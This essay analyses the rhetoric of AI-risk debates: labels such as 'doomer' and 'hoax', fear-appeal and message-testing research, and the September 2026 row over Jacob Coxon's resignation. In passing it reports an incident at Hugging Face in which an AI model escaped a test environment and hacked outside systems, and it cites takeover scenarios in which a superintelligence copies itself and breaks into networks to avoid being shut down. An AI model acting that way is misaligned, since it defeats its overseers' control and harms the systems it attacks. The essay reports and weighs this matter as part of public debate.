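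Narayanan and Kapoor's calmer tone may not explain why they drew better replies than Andreessen did with his insults. Andreessen is a billionaire with money in AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who accept much of what their opponents say about present AI systems. They also wrote two years later, when people had had more time to think about the subject. Any of these differences could explain the better replies. The replies are also not a representative sample, since a writer with a developed argument is more likely to publish a reply than a reader who is merely annoyed. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to give people the same argument with and without the passages about cults.

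### "Normal" as a label

The word "normal" also caused problems. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell, where academics recommend each other's work, admired *AI as Normal Technology* as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker, and predicted that people would misinterpret it in useful ways. One commenter on an online forum thought "normal" was the wrong word for a view that seemed to allow for machines that could do much of human work within a few decades. Another critic suggested that the essay was popular mainly because people, the critic included, wanted it to be true.

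Many readers seem to have taken "normal" to mean "disappointing". Interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed some users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called this "strange" and warned these readers that they might not have understood the thesis. The thesis concerns how fast people and institutions adopt AI, and could be right even if the models improve quickly.

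This distinction matters because part of their evidence is out of date. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The sepsis tool and the electric factories are still good reasons to expect slower change in hospitals and manufacturing, but they are less useful for predicting what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

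Andreessen has since moved closer to this view, with an argument that doesn't require calling anyone a cultist. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarizes his argument that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it.

### Technopanic

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, borrow the term "technopanic" from an earlier article by Thierer, who used it for intense reactions by the public, politicians and academics to new media or technologies. By that definition a technopanic could be justified, but in ordinary English "panic" suggests that people have stopped thinking clearly. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues partly guard against that implication by writing that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics have argued in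 a "levelheaded" way. They direct their criticism at rhetoric meant to frighten people into extreme measures.

Several of the signs they list, such as talk of godlike machines and silence about trade-offs, match Weiss-Blatt and Thierer's earlier criteria for a doomer. The signs they add are sympathy for violence or uprisings against technology, and calls for sweeping controls such as surveillance of research or military action.

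Some of their examples fit well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and suggested that activists vandalize the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

Other examples are arguments with frightening conclusions. Max Tegmark remarks that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity through competence and badly chosen goals, not because it had turned evil or conscious. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that competition could favour selfish AI systems in the way natural selection favours selfish animals. Both may be wrong, but neither urges panic, and Tegmark is correcting the idea of an evil machine familiar from films. If every alarming conclusion counts as extreme rhetoric, then so does every warning of serious danger, regardless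 of its tone.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also write that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are played down. In the count by Allaham and colleagues, however, existential risk was one of the less common harms in the news. Some coverage of extinction was very prominent, including a Time cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY", which may have made such coverage seem more common than it was.

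The historical argument behind "technopanic" has some force. Andreessen notes that people also feared electric lighting, cars and radio, so a new alarm deserves some suspicion. But all of these technologies turned out well. Adding leaded petrol, which public health experts warned about in the 1920s, would make those who raised alarms look wiser. We can learn little about AI from such lists unless someone counts both the warnings that came true and those that did not.

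### Ng's letter and Ball's two essays

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more selective about whom he insults. In his letter to readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely worried about extinction. He reserves the word "propagandists" for organizations that test which messages will turn the public against AI, companies that exaggerate danger to block free competing software, and people who want attention.

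Ng draws a useful distinction but does not keep to it in the letter. He describes a single "anti-AI coalition" that moves from one argument to the next, and calls people who used to warn of extinction "doomsayers" without separating the sincere from the rest. He also accepts much of the substance of the supposed propaganda, since he finds AI-enabled warfare alarming and calls job losses tragic. Testing messages is ordinary political practice, and an organization may do it for a true claim as well as a false one.

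Ng's strongest point is that exaggerated fear can kill people. In his letter, he blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear power, which slowed the building of reactors and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Not building reactors did cause harm through pollution, but the oil companies were only one influence among several, including Three Mile Island and the high cost of the plants. Ng also celebrates that "our community beat it back", meaning the argument about extinction, but by September 2026 that argument was on the front pages again.

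The science writer Philip Ball published two essays that autumn, and the one with the milder headline is the harsher of the two. The New World published the first in September under the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). Prospect published the second in October under a headline closer to a joke, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026).

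The first essay complains of "hyperventilating assertions" but says that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger acted in good faith. It reasonably asks how Hubinger arrived at a risk of extinction above 10 percent. It also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of the Hugging Face incident. On her account, the fault lay with OpenAI's security, because its engineers had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention". People who warn about AI would reply that inattentive operators are part of what worries them.

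The October essay has the milder headline but makes more serious accusations. It calls Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers" and says that the AI industry has "groomed" the public for years to be awed by such claims. It also quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball and Bender have a point, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at predicting the fate of humanity. But the same doubt applies to computer scientists who predict a good outcome.

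Editors usually write headlines, so Ball may not have chosen either one. Researchers could test the same essay under each headline to see whether "stupid, annoying" drives readers away or draws them in.

The technology writer Andrew Sharp mixed insult and argument more openly. When a listener complained that Sharp's podcast did not speak up for ordinary people who were terrified of AI, Sharp (2026) answered in *Some of All Fears* that "some people are just crazy", and called AI leaders "jittery and off-putting". But he also gave objections to particular disaster scenarios that a worried listener could use. For example, launching a nuclear weapon usually requires several people, and most large financial institutions keep backups that are disconnected from any network. These objections do not depend on AI staying weak, since Sharp expects self-improving AI to exist soon.

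### "Accelerationist", "shill" and "denier"

Critics of AI worry have fewer established nicknames than the people they criticize. "Accelerationist" began partly as a name that supporters of faster AI development chose for themselves. Andreessen's firm advertised a podcast episode on the "thermodynamic roots of effective accelerationism" in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). Andreessen has little reason to object to the label, but Narayanan and Kapoor could, because they expect AI to spread slowly and they support safety regulation where market forces are not enough. The label fits Gebru even less, since she is among the industry's strongest opponents.

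People on both sides accuse their opponents of being shills, who argue for a position because they profit from it. One reader suspected Andreessen, a critic of AI worry, of promoting his investments, and Andreessen called safety researchers paid doomers. Gebru has made a similar accusation against rich people who invest heavily in AI and then warn about it, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

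"Denier" implies that the danger from AI is as well established as climate change. The title of Tegmark's 2023 essay for Time, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us with AI*, makes a milder comparison. In the film *Don't Look Up*, a satire widely understood to be about climate change, politicians and journalists ignore astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth.

The comparison with climate denial holds in some respects. Warnings about climate and AI both involve forecasts, which people can take seriously without waiting for a disaster. In both cases, companies with money at stake have reasons to play down the danger. But climate forecasts are based on warming already measured, well-understood physics and broad expert agreement about the cause. Someone who denies that the planet has warmed is denying a measurement, and no equivalent measurement exists for an AI catastrophe.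 Experts on AI also disagree far more. LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent, while Hinton thinks a figure above 10 percent is reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, in this group. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always either going to hit or miss, and further observations settled the matter. In *Don't Look Up*, however, the astronomers have already calculated the comet's path. Calling a critic of AI worry a denier treats AI like that comet, when the two sides still disagree about whether anyone can determine the risk.

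Calling a risk "speculative" should not reassure anyone by itself, because a speculative risk can turn out to be real. Astronomers were right to spend time on an asteroid that had a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth. A critic who says that the risk from AI is certainly zero claims more than the evidence allows, and "overconfident" would describe that mistake without implying dishonesty. "Denier" would be fair for someone who refused to believe documented events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

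### Popular arguments and the shortage of scholarly ones

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a January 2025 paper by seven philosophers and other academics, found that researchers had argued in books and papers that AI might destroy humanity, while the case against this had appeared mainly in interviews, opinion columns and social media posts. It names one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and says there was hardly any other rigorous scholarly work on that side. That may partly explain the critics' reputation for heated language, since a post on X leaves less room for qualifications than a journal article. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay three months later, partly to put their side on "firmer intellectual footing".

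The seven academics reconstructed three popular arguments as premises and conclusions. One of them was the claim that doomsday talk distracts from present harms. Another, which they call the argument from human frailty, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail in some way, for example through careless design, misuse or weak regulation.
2. People can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failures.
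3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which machines take over.

Mitchell's account of the Hugging Face incident illustrates the first step well. The last step is weak because somebody may have to study how a takeover could happen to know which human failures matter most. The first step also has a problem. Several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If that counts as human failure, so does every accident with any technology, and we learn nothing about AI from the first step.

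The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that nobody has to build one. Other writers add that AI depends on people to supply electricity and computer chips, and would need them until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought people would notice an attack and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

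*Examining Popular Arguments* replies that a superintelligence could earn money, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone could switch it off. This is a fair answer to critics who accept, for the sake of argument, that such a machine could exist, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea. Critics might suspect bias because one of the seven academics works at the Future of Life Institute, but they can check each step of the argument for themselves.

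The same paper expresses doubt that companies would agree not to build a dangerous system, because no leading laboratory joined the pause that the institute proposed in 2023. That evidence is weaker now, because OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. OpenAI's pause was still much less than an agreement among all the companies.

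## Fear, hope and concrete harms: tests of how to word a warning about AI

As part of a political argument, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen accused people who warn about AI of spreading fear. The same accusation from ordinary listeners is a different problem, because they are the people the warnings are meant to persuade. By April 2026, specialists were working on this problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a panel discussion in the San Francisco Bay Area on how to talk to regular people about AI catastrophe.

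Some researchers advise people who warn about AI to sound more hopeful, and others advise them to talk about harms closer to their audience's lives. Both recommendations draw on psychological research into other subjects, mainly health.

### Why a frightening message can fail

A fear appeal describes a serious threat and recommends a way to avoid it. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* sets it out roughly as follows:

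1. Listeners judge the threat, asking how bad it would be and whether it could happen to them. If it does not seem serious or likely, the message fails here.
2. If the threat seems high enough, they judge the remedy. They ask whether it would work and whether they are able to carry it out. Psychologists call this belief efficacy.
3. If efficacy is high, people act to reduce the danger. A driver puts the phone away.
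4. If efficacy is low, people reduce their fear instead. The driver decides that texting at the wheel is safe after all.

People can also reduce fear by turning on the person who caused it. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes 1953 research by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who found that some frightened listeners stopped paying attention, some played down the threat and some became aggressive towards the communicator. Calling a warner a fearmonger may therefore be a way of coping with a warning that was too frightening. A listener may also use the word because the danger sounds made up, which means the message failed at step 1. A warner would need to offer frightened listeners a remedy and doubtful listeners evidence.

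AI is a hard case for the theory. A vaccination campaign can tell each person to get vaccinated, but no one person can prevent an AI catastrophe. Many readers can do no more than support a law, and they may reasonably doubt that their support will make a difference, even if they think the law would work.

Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work in health communication. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not increase vaccination. *The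 Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a more favourable meta-analysis, in which fear appeals did change health behaviour. Fear can evidently change the attitudes and intentions people report, but there is less evidence that it changes what they do.

### A fearful article and a hopeful one

Johanna Roniger compared fear with hope in a survey experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on existential risk, helped pay for it. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article about AI, and the fourth served as a comparison.

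All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
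| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not significant |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
| Intention to read more or start a conversation about the risks | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

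Among readers of the fearful article, 9 percent gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the comparison group. The share of readers who gave it the lowest rating was a third as large as in the comparison group.

Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which offset part of its effect. Credibility was the experiment's closest measure of whether people hear a warning as fearmongering. The result suggests that a frightening text can make readers both more worried about AI and more suspicious of the text.

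A summary posted under Roniger's report said that the hopeful appeal created greater support for regulation. Average support was higher for that article than for the other two, but chance could explain the difference. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so hope may have a small advantage that a larger study would detect.

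Roniger attributes the hopeful article's result at least partly to the article's credibility and to readers' belief that regulation would work. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. Both findings fit the theory that a warning needs a threat and a remedy. But Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, not readers' feelings or beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say it would work.

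Hopeful feelings, however, went with less support for the pause. Perhaps readers who learn that others are already reducing a danger see less need for a pause. If so, the best tone depends on what the writer wants people to support.

A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked whether something other than tone could explain the results, since there was only one article for each tone. The hopeful article contained different information, about efforts to reduce the risks, so the experiment tested emphasis framing as well as tone. Roniger acknowledged that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that it was hard to base solid recommendations on it alone.

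### "From Catastrophic to Concrete"

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are much more confident. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction if they want the public to demand regulation. Their paper names no funder. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They think the extinction risk is real and say early warnings moved them to act, so they have no obvious motive to play it down.

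They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, feels unrealistic to someone who expects steady progress.
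- People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and those who try to imagine one may think of *The Terminator*.

None of the three arguments has direct experimental support for AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Roniger's results are some evidence against the argument about death, since the fearful article raised both perceived risk and support for a pause. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample to the argument about personal experience, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count it as a success. They reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it also suggests that people can take a threat seriously even if the earlier catastrophe they know about happened to others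 or was smaller.

Trippenbach and colleagues first look at Google searches for evidence about AI. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about a 16-year-old's suicide that news reports had linked to a chatbot. Searches are a rough measure of political demand, because someone can want a law without looking it up, and the researchers accept that searches do not necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

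Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries supports the choice of alternative subjects. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment, but 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

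The most direct evidence comes from an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the person act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

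Warnings about jobs ranked first, and warnings about children also did well. Warnings about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages without showing how well any of them works. If a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 25, extinction could still finish last. The test had no control group, and it asked people to predict their own behaviour. It also used only three messages per theme, and a single unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

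Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Both themes involve mass death, so avoidance of death cannot by itself explain why extinction came last. Weapons may have done better because they are more familiar, which would support the argument about personal reference points.

A larger randomized trial also found that extinction was a poor way to mobilize people, but its results for job losses were less encouraging. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On an index that set environmental harms at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested environmental messages. Participants in their focus groups cared about losing work but often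 thought it was up to them to retrain, which is also a reason to doubt the appeal of warnings about jobs.

The issues that frighten people may differ from the ones that make them act. Transformer's report on a London protest, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, mentions another Social Change Lab result, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

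### From everyday harms to catastrophic ones

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about everyday harms to produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For instance, a campaign about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same measures to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment".

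The plan could also lead a legislature to pass only narrow rules, such as age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that escaped its developer's control. Trippenbach and colleagues recognize this danger and say campaigners must deliberately connect each everyday harm to the need for broader rules. One activist considered a similar strategy during about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, but came to reject it. The activist had expected people who joined for any reason to come to share the concern about extinction.

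Campaigners also risk their reputation if they fear extinction but campaign about jobs because jobs test better. Opponents can then question their motives. Andrew Ng already calls organizations that test anti-AI messages "propagandists". Campaigners can reduce this risk by saying openly that they worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that this need not hurt their campaign much, since headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

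### The Engagious focus groups

The research firm Engagious tried to combine everyday and catastrophic risks in one message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to scripts about AI. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. The summary names no client or funder.

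The plan was to start with problems participants already recognized, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks and then regulation. In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies make AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious writes that listeners saw the future dangers as conjecture and implausible "fearmongering".

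Participants nevertheless supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In terms of fear-appeal theory, the script offered remedies that people liked but seems to have failed at the first step, because the threat was not believable.

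For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident in which an AI model escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

This fits Barnes and colleagues' finding that people believe a claim less when its source has a conflict of interest. The executives sell AI, whereas listeners could judge the incident for themselves. But the messenger does not always matter. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither has the obvious commercial interest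 of a chief executive.

But focus groups cannot establish that the incident caused the change. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August participants may already have been easier to persuade. The script also changed in other ways. It now included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanizing. People in a focus group also hear each other's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. Even with those figures, a few small groups could not show what share of Americans would react the same way.

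Focus groups are better at revealing how people reason. Conservatives grudgingly accepted particular rules but disliked "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. This may help explain why, as Roniger mentions, Republicans saw more risk from AI but supported regulation less. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. A more frightening description of the threat would not address these doubts.

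Engagious also tested an optimistic script against the warning. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, or its picture of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Exaggerated hope can apparently fail to persuade people too. But Engagious says the script contained weak arguments, so its failure is poor evidence of how a more careful critic of worries about AI would do.

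### The blunt warnings of September 2026

About three weeks after the last focus group, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger told the public that AI might kill everyone, a message Trippenbach and colleagues advise against. Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg, and some members of Congress called for urgent action.

This response is hard to reconcile with the paper's strongest claim, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. In an earlier poll, which YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). These people could at least contemplate the idea when asked about it, which also casts doubt on the claim.

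It is less clear whether bluntness caused the response. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations that drew far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's announcement on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about 1 million in two days, although Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the quoted sentence Leike complains that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and does not mention anyone dying, so Coxon's blunter wording may have helped. Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning is a better comparison because Hinton put a number on the chance of catastrophe and the political response was much weaker.

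Circumstances had changed since then. Lichtenberg points out that opposition to data centres barely existed in 2023 but has since become widespread. The incident that Engagious described to its focus groups had also been in the news. Lichtenberg adds that attention can generate more attention through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with both true and false claims.

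Trippenbach and colleagues could therefore argue that September supports them, because everyday grievances had prepared the public to listen. But if they credit every successful warning of extinction to earlier concrete harms, it is hard to say what would count against their advice. An experiment could settle part of the question by randomly assigning people to read about data centres, a real incident or neither, and then giving everyone the same blunt warning.

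Some people who warn about AI had argued for bluntness well before Coxon resigned. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that many people who understand the danger are too cowardly in how they talk about it, and that cowardly messages are useless at best because they don't focus attention on the real problems. Its evidence includes a book about the danger whose endorsements impressed a friend who had helped draft a California AI bill. But endorsers are a select group, so their support is weak evidence of how the public would react.

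A public event at Harvard provided a small test of longer, frank discussion, with a talk about existential risk followed by a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developers proceeded unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend and already thought the risk very high, and the study had no comparison group. The result shows that some newcomers will listen to a detailed argument about extinction, which one line in a message test can rarely give them.

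Trippenbach and colleagues were mainly interested in lasting political action, and attention is only a first step towards it. By late October, 29,455 people had signed Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition asking Congress for binding safety laws. That is far fewer than 100 million views, but many of those views came from people who never saw the petition, and one person can account for several. Earlier in the year, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures helped defeat a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Its signers were opposing a specific project that a local authority could stop, so they had much better reason to think their signatures would matter.

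Many of Coxon's readers had no such target. Forlini recounts that a friend who covers arts and culture asked for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The friend took the threat seriously enough to ask for a remedy. According to fear-appeal theory, this is the point at which a warning either leads to action or fails.

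## The September 2026 dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon wrote the last of his seven posts for researchers at AI companies, who, unlike most of his readers, could do something about an AI catastrophe. He asked them whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Within three weeks, President Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, signed a safety agreement with six companies and told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

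### Coxon's argument and the call for slower development

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, 8 September. Coxon argued roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", transform whole fields and acquire real power.
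2. The people building them believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many of them sound calmer in the press than in private.
3. They carry on regardless. Many at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.
4. A private company should not take such a gamble.
5. American companies could agree to slow down, but preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

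Outsiders could not check what Coxon said about private conversations, but a colleague confirmed part of it the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

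Hubinger's post made it hard for critics to say that Coxon had invented his colleagues' fears, but it did not confirm everything Coxon claimed. "Within the next decade" runs to 2036, several years later than Coxon's date, and two people from one company cannot speak for everyone who builds AI. Yann LeCun, who also builds AI, puts the chance of catastrophe close to zero.

On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined in. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face suggested what a more powerful group of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

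Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He expected the proposal to draw the same accusations as Anthropic's earlier warnings, which people had dismissed as "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

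Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Musk said on a podcast that when people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*).

### "Hoax" and "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Trump responded on Monday, 14 September, with six posts on his social network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes one that begins "I am the Hoax Buster". In the posts, Trump compared fears of an AI takeover to the investigation into his links with Russia and to warnings about climate change. He described opponents of AI as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

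"Hoax" goes further than "doomer" because it alleges that somebody knowingly made up the danger. That is close to the charge of fearmongering and needs the same kind of evidence. Trump instead asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports. If the rules would do that, the executives' call for them is a reason to believe their warning, because a warning is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests.

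Trump's question also contradicts David Sacks's theory that AI companies want rules because rules would protect them from competitors. Legum complained instead that Amodei's proposals were "relatively toothless". These criticisms cannot all be right, because they treat the same plan as ruinous, profitable and empty for the same company. Legum's reading fits the text better than Trump's, because the only step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators, and any limit on its pace depended on other companies agreeing. Stock prices slipped that Monday as investors considered how a slowdown would affect demand for chips and data centres, so the warning was at least not good for AI shares in general.

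In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

Before Coxon resigned, Sacks was already complaining about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the "propaganda money" behind it, as Fortune (2025) discussed in November 2025. The money came largely from people in effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence to do the most good. Some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including one caused by AI. After Coxon's thread spread, Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast *All-In* suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop", short for psychological operation. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that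 they linked it to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. By 16 September, Sacks was suggesting that the resignation itself was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Sacks already had what Gamson and Modigliani call a "package" that could explain the event, which may be why his theory spread so quickly. Coxon's supporters had one too, the "runaway" package. But Sacks could apply his theory to any prominent warning, so people can't learn much from it about this one.

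Other public figures treated the danger as real. On the day of Trump's posts, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action on what he described as "unprecedented risks". The same day, it emerged that King Charles III, whose worries about nanotechnology had made news in 2003, would host AI companies in Scotland. China's minister of state security had warned the day before that AI endangered the country's national security, although Trump wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI.

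### "Researcher", "rant" and "whistleblower"

Journalists used several labels for Coxon and his thread besides "researcher" and "doomsayer", which appeared in the Fortune and Information headlines. Comic Sands, an entertainment site, called the thread an "alarming rant" in a second headline on the page of its story *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns AI 'Could Kill Us' This Decade* (2026).

Coxon set out an argument in seven short posts, and in one of them he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination", whereas a rant is usually long, angry and disorganized. The story was fairer than its headline. It contained a joke that Coxon feared the *Terminator* films would turn into documentaries, but it mostly quoted him, pointed readers to all seven posts and included his appeal to other researchers.

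Stanciuc called Coxon a "researcher" and presented his argument with unusual care. The article explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. The Information used the label "doomsayer" but still treated the resignation as important news. It described the "shock waves" the resignation had sent through the AI industry and mentioned the probability that another Anthropic specialist had given.

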